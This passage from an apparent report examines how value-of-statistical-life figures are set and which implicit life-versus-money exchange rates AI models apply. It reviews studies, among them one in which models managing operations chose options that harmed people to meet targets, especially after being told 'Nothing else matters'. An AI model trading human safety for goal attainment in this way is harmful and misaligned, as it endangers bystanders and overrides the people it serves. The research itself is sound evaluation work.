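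This is a good reason not to make poor people buy more safety than they want, but it doesn't justify exposing them to more danger. Suppose a company can build a polluting plant near a rich town or a poor one of the same size, and the plant would raise each resident's risk of death by the same amount in either place. If the company uses each town's own VSL, the harm looks smaller in the poor town. But the poor town's lower VSL shows only that its residents would pay less to keep the plant away, and they have less money to pay with.

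### Consent to one's own risk

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling object that agencies estimate the value of life from workers who accept a risk for pay, then apply it to people who breathe or drink pollution without having agreed to it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that wages are a poor guide even to what the workers themselves value. A father who works in a mine to support his family may see the job as an obligation, and he hasn't named a price at which other people may endanger him.

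Viscusi's best answer is a case from the early 1980s in which using workers' own choices led to more protection. The US workplace safety agency proposed a rule on labelling dangerous chemicals and valued the deaths it would prevent mainly by the victims' lost earnings and medical bills. The White House budget office rejected the rule because it cost too much. Viscusi then valued the same deaths using a value of a statistical life (VSL) based on the extra pay workers accept for riskier jobs. The benefits now exceeded the costs, and the rule went ahead.

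The history supports using wages to estimate how much a safety measure is worth, but it doesn't settle whether anyone may impose the risk. Sunstein accepts that some risks violate people's rights and that willingness to pay is the wrong test for those. A delivery company doesn't gain the right to endanger children on a residential street by showing that its customers value the time saved at more than the children's VSL.

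Consent also affects which amount an analyst should measure. If residents are entitled to clean air, the analyst should measure what they would accept to give it up, not what they would pay to keep it. In the mug experiment, the amount people would accept was about 2.3 times the amount they would pay. If the same ratio held for a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, residents who would pay $50 to avoid the risk would want about $114 to accept it, and the VSL would rise from $5 million to $11.4 million. Mugs are a weak basis for estimating the gap, but the example shows how much the VSL can depend on whether residents have a right to clean air.

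### Counting well-being instead of money

The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues in *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019) that analysts should add up changes in people's well-being instead of the money they would pay. The formula for this, called a social welfare function, takes estimates of how well each person's life goes under a policy and combines them into one score, which can give extra weight to people who are worse off.

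Suppose Ann has $4 million of lifetime wealth and Ben has $1 million. As in the earlier expected-utility example, the value of being alive is the square root of wealth and the value of being dead is zero, so Ann's life scores 2,000 and Ben's scores 1,000. Their VSLs are $8 million and $2 million, and the average is $5 million.

A safety measure would lower Ben's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 and cost $300. Ben would gain 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 in expected well-being. He would lose 0.15 if he paid the $300 himself, while Ann would lose only 0.075 if she paid it, because she is richer.

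| Who pays the $300 | Net benefit at Ben's own VSL | Net benefit at the average VSL | Change in total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −$100 | +$200 | +0.025 |
| Ben | −$100 | +$200 | −0.05 |

The measure fails a cost-benefit test that uses Ben's own VSL and passes one that uses the average VSL, no matter who pays. Under the social welfare function, it is worthwhile if Ann pays but not if Ben does. This result is consistent with Sunstein's view that Ben shouldn't have to buy safety he can't afford, but it also shows that protecting him can be worth more than he would pay.

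Measuring benefits in well-being instead of dollars can also change who gets protection. Suppose a third party will pay to lower either Ann's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 or Ben's by 3 in 10,000. At their own values of a statistical life (VSLs), Ann's protection is worth $800 and Ben's $600, so Ann should get it by that measure. But Ben would gain more well-being, 0.3 compared with Ann's 0.2.

For equal reductions in risk, Ann's protection is still worth twice as much as Ben's under the simple total, because she has a better life to lose. Many people will find that unacceptable. Adler favours giving extra weight to the worse off, for example by taking the square root of each score before adding. Ann's life then scores about 44.7 and Ben's 31.6, which reduces the ratio to 1.4. A uniform VSL reduces it to 1, but only by ignoring their circumstances.

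A social welfare function needs judgements that people's choices can't supply. Ann's and Ben's choices may show how each of them trades money against risk, but not how Ann's well-being compares with Ben's or how much priority Ben should get. An AI that used a social welfare function would need another source for those judgements, and they could change its advice as much as the choice of a VSL does. The advantage is that other people can see and dispute these judgements.

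### The same dispute in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, but they disagree about whether people's preferences are the right target. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets. The table applies them to the car buyer, who has told her assistant to order the cheapest version of a particular car.

| Target | What the assistant follows | What it does about the $600 package |
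|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her words, taken literally | Leaves it off |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant by them | Leaves it off, unless she was thinking only of comforts such as leather seats |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour implies | Leaves it off, because she refused similar protection at $400 |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Adds it, if she refused last time because she underestimated the benefit |
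| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Adds it, if she has no better use for $600 |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | Also considers other people, for example if the package protects pedestrians |

Gabriel thinks that satisfying revealed preferences is at best a weak stand-in for happiness or autonomy. People adapt to deprivation, choose things that harm them, and have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Inferring goals from behaviour is also technically difficult, because many different sets of goals can explain the same choices. Behaviour is least informative about rare situations such as emergencies, which may be where an AI most needs guidance on risk.

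Informed preferences correct some mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Objective interests leave out the rights of others. Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with moral principles that combine several of the targets. One such principle is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they like unless they harm someone else. An assistant following it would let the car buyer skip protection for herself but wouldn't let her preference for speed determine how much risk pedestrians face. People disagree about which principles to adopt, so Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose them.

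Computer scientists and economists who study recommendation systems have also argued that behaviour can be a poor guide to what people value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself with whatever its owner eats. The owner likes crisps too much and has coped by buying small bags. Because the crisps always disappear, the pantry orders bigger bags, and the owner eats more than they want to. The pantry predicts the owner's behaviour well without identifying what the owner values, and more data of the same kind would improve its predictions without fixing the problem. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, likewise attribute such failures to psychological biases in the choices that algorithms learn from, not to weak technology.

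Kleinberg and Mullainathan also describe an audit of Facebook. It found that the main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race or, in India, a different religion, even after accounting for how much the content interested users. Users said they valued posts from both groups of friends equally. The pattern didn't appear in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where people choose more deliberately. This suggests that the feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks.

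They propose comparing several kinds of behaviour and giving more weight to the deliberate kind. For risks to life, an AI might trust a driver's considered choice of car more than their speed when late for work. They would also survey a small number of people carefully and use the answers to interpret the behaviour of a much larger group. But deliberate choices can also be wrong, and survey answers can be unreliable. Abdel Haq and colleagues note that people may say relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job, so an analyst has to decide whether to believe the statement or the choice.

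Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe the problem as an error:

error = what a person chooses − what they would choose after careful thought, with all the information available at the time.

Relying on revealed preference assumes people make almost no errors in their choices. Nudging them towards one option, as automatic enrolment does, assumes everyone errs in the same direction. Ludwig and colleagues want AI to help people reduce their own errors by explaining the options and supplying missing facts. They model this on a savings programme in which workers discussed their finances with an adviser. Of those who met the adviser, 28 percent raised their savings at once, 56 percent arranged to do so at their next pay rise and 16 percent chose no increase. A single default would not have allowed for those differences. But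 an adviser that supplies the facts can also influence the decision, so the method depends on the AI presenting the risks fairly.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences should be the target even after such help. They argue that people construct preferences from values such as health, honesty and loyalty. In their model, a person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another if possible, and decides. Sometimes the values can't be weighed, because the options are good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal either, so there is no rate of tradeoff between the values for an AI to learn.

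Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a single scale of preferences can work for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people usually know how much comfort they would give up to save time. But a tradeoff rate learned from one task may not apply to another, and preferences change as people learn, reflect or adapt to their surroundings. For broader systems, they would align the AI with standards suited to its role, such as what a good assistant would do, instead of with preferences. The people affected would agree on those standards.

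Such standards can explain why an assistant should respect its user's instructions while a system that drafts safety rules should treat citizens alike. They are not enough to determine whether $600 is too much for a 1-in-10,000 reduction in the risk of death. A good assistant would still need to estimate what the money and the safety were worth to this buyer, and her past choices would be part of the evidence.

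### When a choice is good evidence

According to Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues quote, preferences should be "self-interested, well-informed, and undistorted" before anyone relies on them. For choices about risk, an analyst or an AI can break these conditions into more specific checks.

| Condition | How to check it | A choice that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person actively chose | See whether the choice changes with the default | Staying in a savings plan after automatic enrolment |
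| They knew roughly how big the risk was | Ask them to estimate it | Taking the Sierra Leone ferry because it seemed the safest crossing |
| They bore both the risk and the cost | Find out who could be hurt and who pays | Legislators raising a speed limit |
| They could afford the alternative | See whether the choice changes when they have more cash or credit | A Kenyan family with almost no money using the nearest spring |
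| They would choose the same way again | Vary the wording and the timing | Skipping a medical test they had planned to take |
| The risk was similar to the one now at issue | Compare its size and kind | Using a choice about a 1-in-100,000 risk to value an even chance of death |

Few choices pass every check. The soldiers actively chose to reenlist, they had a large personal stake in the decision, and the death rates were public. But many were short of cash, some probably acted from duty, and reenlisting is very different from giving up armour. Their low VSL is decent evidence of how they weighed bonuses against danger, but weaker evidence of how much they valued armour.

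A choice that fails one check can still be informative if we know the direction of the error. If a poor family pays $100 for a smoke alarm, a richer family that cares equally about safety would probably pay at least as much. But if the poor family refuses, that is only weak evidence of how much they care.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing a whole group's choices by giving a random sample of its members more information and seeing how many change their minds. If few do, the original choices probably reflected considered judgement. If many do, an AI shouldn't base a rate on what the others chose without the information.

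A person's explicit instruction about her own risk doesn't have to pass all these checks, because it is a decision she has the authority to make as well as evidence of what she values. If the car buyer understands what the package does and still says no, she doesn't also have to prove that she would say no on another day or with more money. But even if the delivery company and its customers made active, informed and consistent choices about speed for years, those choices wouldn't show what risk the families of children on the route accept.

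## The exchange rates AI models already apply

An AI that routes a company's delivery vans has to choose between streets even if nobody has told it how to weigh time saved against danger to children along the way. Suppose a shortcut saves the company $5,000 a year and adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance that a van kills someone. An AI that takes the shortcut acts as though preventing an expected death were worth less than $5 million, even if no such figure appears in its instructions or reasoning. Researchers have tried to measure these implicit rates by giving language models large numbers of choices. The rates they find vary with the wording of the question, the task and the goal in the model's instructions.

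### From forced choices to a ratio

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method. The researchers described two states of the world to a model and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For example, ten Americans might survive an otherwise fatal illness in one state, and one Japanese person in the other. The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each one.

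They then fitted a utility to every outcome, which is a score for how strongly the model's choices favour it. Each score has an average, μ, and a spread, σ, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. The probability that it picks outcome x over outcome y is

Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Equal averages give a probability of 50 percent, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84 percent. The fit finds the averages and spreads that best reproduce all the recorded choices. Across 500 outcomes and 23 models, larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. The largest models almost never went in circles by preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x.

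An exchange rate also needs quantities. For each good, such as lives in a particular country, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores for different numbers, N:

utility = a × ln(N) + b.

On this curve, going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 500 to 1,000. The exchange rate comes from finding the quantities at which two goods have the same utility. If both curves have the same slope, a, then one life from the first country equals

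e^((b₁ − b₂) ÷ a)

lives from the second.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, the method gave an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. The OECD's VSLs rise with national income, so they would rank those three countries in the opposite order. Mazeika and colleagues add that if someone asks the model directly whether it prefers one nationality, the answer may be no.

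The last step of the method can turn a weak preference into a large ratio. Suppose every outcome has a spread of 1 and the slope is 0.2. A ratio of 10 to 1 then requires a gap of only 0.2 × ln(10) ≈ 0.46 between the curves, at which the model picks one Japanese person over one American about 63 percent of the time. With a slope of 1, the same ratio requires a gap of 2.3, and the model picks the Japanese person about 95 percent of the time. A ratio of 10 to 1 can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one nationality, or that its choices respond very little to the number of people who survive.

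### Rewording the question

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader described rerunning some of the experiments with the researchers' code. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, chose to receive $30 over saving a person from a terminal illness 68 percent of the time, but it almost always saved the person when the reader swapped the order of the options. Its explanation for taking the money was that $30 would benefit it directly, and it showed no sign of understanding that the person would then die.

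The reader suspected that the model was comparing two pieces of news. People recover from serious illnesses every day, so news of one more recovery changes little, whereas an unexpected $30 is welcome. To rule out that interpretation, the reader spelled out both consequences of each option, so that the choice was between receiving $30 while the person died and receiving nothing while the person survived. GPT-4o mini saved the person more than 99.9 percent of the time, whichever option came first. When the reader made the same change to the full experiment, both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, though the ratios still weren't exactly 1 to 1.

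Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that GPT-4o mini always saved the person when he tried the $30 question. He said sums of money ranked near the bottom in this experiment, so they had little effect on the ratios between countries. The original wording specified people "who would otherwise die", which he thought made the choice clear enough. He also argued that always picking the first option indicates indifference, and that averaging over both orders accounts for this. When the reader tried the $30 question again, the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the person by about 90 to 10.

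Mazeika's reply reasonably defends the ratios as a summary of how GPT-4o answers one kind of question. But he accepted that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. An AI at work usually has some chance to reason and far more information than a two-line question provides. The 10-to-1 ratio is therefore poor evidence of how GPT-4o would compare a charity working in Japan with one working in the United States.

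### The same model in different tasks

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's rates carry over from one task to another. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sometimes a model answered a direct question, and sometimes it had to make the same choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

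Half of the experiment covered 50 outcomes, including a death averted in each of seven world regions and sums of money from $1 to $100 million. The broad ranking of these outcomes barely changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), but the exchange rates were much less stable. The researchers calculated the exchange rate for each pair of outcomes by dividing one fitted utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then compared the largest rate with the smallest. The largest was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair, and 1.89 times for human life against money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with a median ratio of 3.68, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive, with 1.69.

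Comparing the highest of five results with the lowest emphasises the extremes, and some of the difference is probably chance. Between two typical contexts, the median shift was 1.55-fold. But the figure for life and money may understate the problem, because it is a ratio of utilities, and the study doesn't show how much the rate changes in dollars. Suppose a model values a life the same as $1 million in one context, and the ratio is 1.89 times as high in another. If utility rises in proportion to money, the life is worth $1.89 million in the second context. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, as it does with the number of lives in Mazeika and colleagues' curves, and $1 has zero utility, the life is worth about $220 billion.

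Even a 1.89-fold change in dollars could reverse a decision. A system that valued preventing a death at $8 million in one document and $15 million in another would reject a rule costing $10 million per death prevented in the first and approve it in the second. The US health department's low and high estimates of the VSL differ by more, at $6.6 million and $21.5 million, but that range reflects disagreement among studies, and an analyst can see it and test a decision against both ends. The models' rates changed with the kind of text the models were writing, which has no bearing on what a life is worth.

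Context also had a larger effect than minor changes in wording. The researchers checked this with one model, Llama 3.3 70B, in the other half of the experiment, which asked models to compare countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37 percent of tests, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing the question and 5 percent for changing the setting that controls randomness.

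A model writing a Reddit post may just be predicting what a Reddit user would say, and Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. For someone relying on the output, the result matters more than the cause. Answers to the bare question differed from those in other contexts more than answers in any context except Reddit did, so the bare question isn't a neutral starting point. A safety test that uses only bare questions may therefore measure rates that the model doesn't apply in its actual work.

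### Whether the rates guide behaviour

If a fitted utility works like a human desire, a model should try harder when success brings about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had, for outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality. The fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

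They then asked each model to write essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions said that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version and low in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which.

The work written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote no better even when winning would save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Work written after a direct appeal for effort won 77 percent of the time, so the models could do better. They also did worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

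This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't motivate models as desires motivate people. It is weaker evidence about tradeoffs, because an AI can put no extra effort into an essay and still recommend the option that its fitted utilities favour. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a fire, they gave their highest-utility answer more than 60 percent of the time. The link to behaviour seems stronger in advice and decisions, which is where exchange rates matter most.

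*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) put models in a position closer to that of the delivery company's AI. Each model managed an operation, such as a farm or a hospital, and had to choose between an option that met its target but harmed some people, for example through minor injuries or lost jobs, and a safe option that performed worse. In a control set, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would choose it. The researchers also repeated the test with the added instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters."

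| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk | Avoided harming people after the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

The models could tell which options were harmful, since their harm ratings were similar to people's. They differed in how much weight they gave the harm. Every model avoided harm more often when the harmful option affected 15 percent of people instead of 5 percent, and some also accepted harm more readily when the benefit to the operation was larger. To that extent, they were trading harm against benefit. Claude Sonnet 4's choices look more like a general rule against damage, since it usually gave up its target even to protect furniture.

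Simhi and colleagues tested these models in August and September 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scenarios are artificial, because a real manager could look for a third option and would rarely face such explicit pressure. Still, adding a two-sentence instruction reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of avoiding harm from 56 percent to under 1 percent. A company that tells its routing system to put delivery times first may be lowering the value the system places on pedestrians' safety, even if the instruction doesn't mention them.

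### What models charge for time and discomfort

*Cash or Comfort?* measured rates directly in money. Six models acted as personal assistants and decided whether a user should accept a payment for some inconvenience. The researchers varied the payment to find the amount at which each model switched from no to yes. For an extra hour's wait before an appointment, that amount was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, it was about €1 for Llama 3.3 and almost €150 for GPT-4o, while Mixtral 8x22B refused even €1,000.

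These models are now out of date, but the study shows how easily such prices can change. Writing the request in the first person cut GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait from €5.32 to €2.49 and raised Gemini's from €0.20 to €1.19. In Chinese, Llama rejected €1,000 for the same wait it would accept for about €1 in English. Several models also rejected money that came with no inconvenience, sometimes on the grounds that the offer seemed suspicious.

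The price of an hour also affects safety decisions, because faster travel is usually riskier. When American states raised their rural speed limits, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. Those hours are worth €25,000 at Gemini's price and about €1.4 million at Claude's. An hour of driving may be worth more or less than an hour in a waiting room, but an assistant that put a very low price on time would tell people to drive slowly for almost any gain in safety.

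*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) repeated the waiting test with five newer models, changing only the user's country. The test covered 193 countries and offered $1 to $25 for a 60-minute delay. All five models set the highest average price for users in Europe, and four of the five set the lowest for users in Africa.

| Model | Average price in Africa | Average price in Europe |
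|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 |

Average income explained more than 80 percent of the differences between countries for DeepSeek's model and GLM-5.2, but less than 40 percent for the other three. The wording of the question also mattered. Under one of three versions, Mistral's model gave the maximum of $25 for every country in the world. Because answers were capped, the results don't show how much higher some prices might have gone.

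A lower price in a poorer country can be good for the user, because someone who earns $2 an hour may be glad to wait an hour for $3. It can also do harm, such as when a company's system uses it to decide whose appointments to delay. Public bodies have openly debated whether values should vary with income, and have answered differently for income differences within a country than for those between countries. Each of these models applies its own, different answer.

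Models come closer to human values when they are told to play a particular person. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) told GPT-4o to imagine being a driver of a certain age, sex, education and income, then had it rank 13 routes that differed in time, cost and whether there were trucks on the road. Its average value of travel time was similar to people's. The value also changed with income and the purpose of the trip in the same direction as people's, but less strongly, especially with income. A model like this may therefore be a fair guide to the average driver but a bad one for drivers with unusually high or low incomes.

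### GPT-5.4 and the American public

The most detailed comparison of a model with people on length of life is the life-story experiment by Abdel Haq and colleagues. They built the stories from 28 short biographies, with ages at death ranging from 60 to 90. They analyzed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to match the US adult population. They told GPT-5.4 to answer as an adult American, and it made each choice twice, once immediately and once after reasoning. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have learned them in training.

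Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's correlation with a person was 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first, so it agreed with people about two-thirds of the time. The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 can predict people's preferences better than they can. People's answers are noisy, and about a quarter of participants changed their answer when they saw the same pair again four weeks later. People also want different things. After allowing for noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that an average of 80 percent of people prefer the more popular story in a pair. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore agree with a random person more often than a second random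 person would. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's favourite 86 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 92 percent when it reasoned first, though the margins of error are wide.

An exchange rate requires more than picking the favourite. The researchers estimated how strongly choices responded to differences in income and in length of life, and divided the second by the first to get the value of a longer life in terms of income. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it responded 1.84 times as strongly as people did to length of life and 1.27 times as strongly to income. Its relative value for a longer life was therefore

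1.84 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.45

times the human one, or 44 percent higher before rounding. That difference could be due to chance. After reasoning, the two figures were 2.02 and 0.89, which put its value 126 percent above the human one, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap that large.

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at matching the rate at which they traded income for years. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking parts of a story, while a tradeoff between income and years may depend more on intuition. This complicates plans to use a model's own judgement, because developers often let models reason before important decisions.

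Other OpenAI models' values ranged from 72 percent below the human figure for GPT-4o mini to 42 percent above it for o3. GPT-4o's value was only 5 percent below, although the same model had produced the 10-to-1 ratio between Japanese and American lives. The experiment didn't measure a VSL, but for scale, applying the lowest and highest gaps to the US health department's VSL of $14.1 million would give about $4 million and $20 million. Errors of that size would change many decisions.

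The human figure is a limited benchmark. It is a stated preference, and the study didn't check it against what people give up for safety in practice. It is also an average, so a model that matched it perfectly would describe the American public as a whole but could be badly wrong for the car buyer deciding about a $600 safety package. Abdel Haq and colleagues tried giving the model each respondent's age, sex and family situation, and then their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, risk and long life. Neither meaningfully improved its predictions. Assistants that can see a user's past choices have more information about that user's preferences.

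### When nobody chooses a rate

An AI told to use neither official values nor observed choices, by someone who distrusts both, would still have to send the delivery vans down one street or the other. The exchange rate implied by its choice would depend on the model's training, the form of the task and how the company worded its instructions. The company would therefore have a large influence over how much risk the children bear, and could have it without stating a figure or even intending to.

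Such a rate is also hard to challenge. A parent who lives on the delivery route has no published figure to object to, and a regulator who tested the model with simple questions might find a different rate from the one it applies when planning routes. An official value can be wrong by millions of dollars, but because it is published, people can find the error and adjust for it.

The models' valuations could still be useful evidence. If a researcher fixes the model and the wording, then checks the results against people's answers, a model like GPT-5.4 might cheaply estimate what the public would say. But this amounts to choosing stated preferences as the guide and using the model to estimate them. Developers can also change a model's values through training, but someone still has to decide whose preferences the model should follow. Mazeika and colleagues retrained one to match the preferences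 of a simulated citizens' assembly, based on profiles from US census data, and found that this reduced its political bias.

None of these studies tested whether giving a model an official rate makes its decisions more consistent. A rate should help when the model shows its calculation. At $14.1 million per expected death, a 1-in-1,000 risk of death costs $14,100, so a shortcut that adds that risk to save $5,000 isn't worth taking. But the effect of two extra sentences on Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that a model could follow a strongly worded goal in its instructions instead of the rate beside it. The company would need to test its routing system with both the rate and the goal in the instructions.

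## What deferring to official rates would achieve, and where it does not apply

If the delivery company writes $14.1 million per expected death into its routing system's instructions and the system follows them, the company is deferring to the US health department, even if its own engineers would have picked another figure. Deferring could save more lives for the same money, give outsiders a number they can dispute, and make the system harder to persuade to take risks. Any fixed number would have some of these benefits, but only a public one comes with a public procedure for challenging it.

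### More lives for the same money

If one safety programme prevents a death for every $1 million it spends and another spends $50 million per death prevented, moving $50 million from the second to the first prevents 49 more deaths at no extra cost. The gain from each further transfer shrinks as the cheaper programme uses up its best opportunities, and it disappears once the last dollar in each programme buys the same reduction in risk. Both programmes can reach that point without consulting each other if they approve every measure that costs less than $14.1 million per death prevented and reject the rest. Thousands of AI systems working for different owners could do the same.

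Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

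In a second study, Tengs and John Graham calculated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by redirecting the money it already spent. Graham called the failure to do so "statistical murder". Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objects that much of this money was never spent. Of the study's 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and EPA had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs told the Senate that the study had assumed only 20 measures were not implemented at all, so it must have treated at least 59 of the other 79 environmental measures as at least partly in force. Tengs suggested that companies might have adopted some of them voluntarily, which Heinzerling finds implausible given what they cost.

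EPA had often rejected such measures because their costs seemed to exceed their benefits, so in those cases officials were already following the consistency argument. The argument also assumes that someone can move the money. If EPA drops a rule that would cost paper mills $50 million, the mills keep that money and no hospital receives it. According to Heinzerling, less than 2 percent of the lives in the second study, or at most about 1,200, came from rearranging EPA's own regulatory programmes. A shared rate therefore helps most when one body controls the whole budget, as when an AI divides a highway department's safety funds among hundreds of junctions.

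Consistency also doesn't determine which rate programmes should share. Programmes that all value a life at $3 million are as consistent as programmes that all use $30 million, but the two groups will buy very different amounts of safety.

A uniform rate can make poorer people buy more safety than they want. It can also favour a policy that leaves both rich and poor worse off. *Distribution and Disputation* (Banzhaf 2023) gives an example in which the rich have a VSL of $8 million, the poor have one of $4 million, and an analyst applies the average of $6 million to everyone. Two policies each prevent 150 deaths.

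| Policy | Group | Deaths prevented | Cost to the group | Net benefit at $6 million | Net benefit at the group's own VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Rich | 50 | $250 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| C | Poor | 100 | $400 million | $200 million | $0 |
| D | Rich | 100 | $600 million | $0 | $200 million |
| D | Poor | 50 | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |

At the uniform rate, policy C ranks above policy D, at $250 million to $200 million. Yet both groups are better off under D. Policy C makes the poor pay an extra $300 million to prevent 50 more deaths among themselves, or $6 million per death prevented, when they are willing to pay only $4 million.

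Using each group's own VSL creates a different problem, because it can favour a policy that saves 100 more rich people over an equally expensive one that saves 150 more poor people, as in another of Banzhaf's examples. To solve this, Banzhaf proposes combining each group's own VSL with distributional weights. An AI that has only a single official rate can't use group VSLs or apply those weights.

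### A number that people can dispute

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses "scrutability" to mean how well outsiders can follow the reasons and tradeoffs behind a government decision and tell who is responsible for it. Outsiders can do both with the health department's VSL, because the department publishes the derivation under its own name, but they would struggle to do either with a rate hidden inside a language model.

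People do use their chance to object. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned EPA's nationwide ban on asbestos products, partly because the judges disagreed with the agency's cost-benefit analysis. Opponents could attack the analysis because EPA had to put it on the record.

But objecting to an official number takes time and money. Caputo writes that EPA recently took three years to change one number, the national air-quality standard for fine particles. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. A trade association can take part in that process more easily than a parent on a delivery route.

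Agencies' own use of AI could make their analyses harder to follow again. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact, but these totals don't show how many involve benefit-cost analysis. The transport department plans to draft safety rules with Gemini, and major rules require a benefit-cost analysis. If Gemini also drafted that analysis, using the official value of a statistical life would make one assumption visible, but the model could still influence which studies the department trusted and which effects it counted.

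Caputo proposes extending the public record to cover such systems. An agency would keep a dossier on each model's purpose, testing and versions, and a big enough change to the model would count as amending the rule it applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly. Caputo also expects AI to help outsiders by finding the assumptions that matter in a long record. A residents' group could ask an assistant to find the VSL in a 200-page document and redo the calculations with a different value.

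### Pressure from the user, and from the government

The managerial test by Simhi and colleagues put several kinds of pressure on the AI to accept harm. In the scenarios, the harm was statistically small and hard to trace, the AI risked being shut down if it missed its targets, and competitors were already taking the harmful option. Competitors' choices have no bearing on how much a child's safety is worth, so a routing system that applies a fixed rate can ignore them.

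A fixed rate protects the VSL from manipulation, but not the risk estimate. At $14.1 million per death, the shortcut that saves $5,000 a year fails because its 1-in-1,000 risk costs $14,100. If the operator persuades the system that the risk is 1 in 3,000, the cost falls to $4,700 and the shortcut passes. The operator probably supplies the accident data, so the risk estimate may be easier to distort than the VSL. Deferring on the VSL therefore does little good unless somebody independent also checks the risk.

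Banzhaf recounts a similar argument among economists around 1970 over federal water projects. One group, at the research institute Resources for the Future, wanted analysts to reduce each project to a single measure of net benefit. They feared that weighing several objectives, some without prices, would invite political manipulation. A group at Harvard feared that using a single measure would invite it instead, because if legislators cared about things the measure left out, officials would adjust the numbers until it produced the result the legislators wanted. The Harvard group's worry applies to the delivery company, which has more reason to distort the risk estimate once it can't change the VSL.

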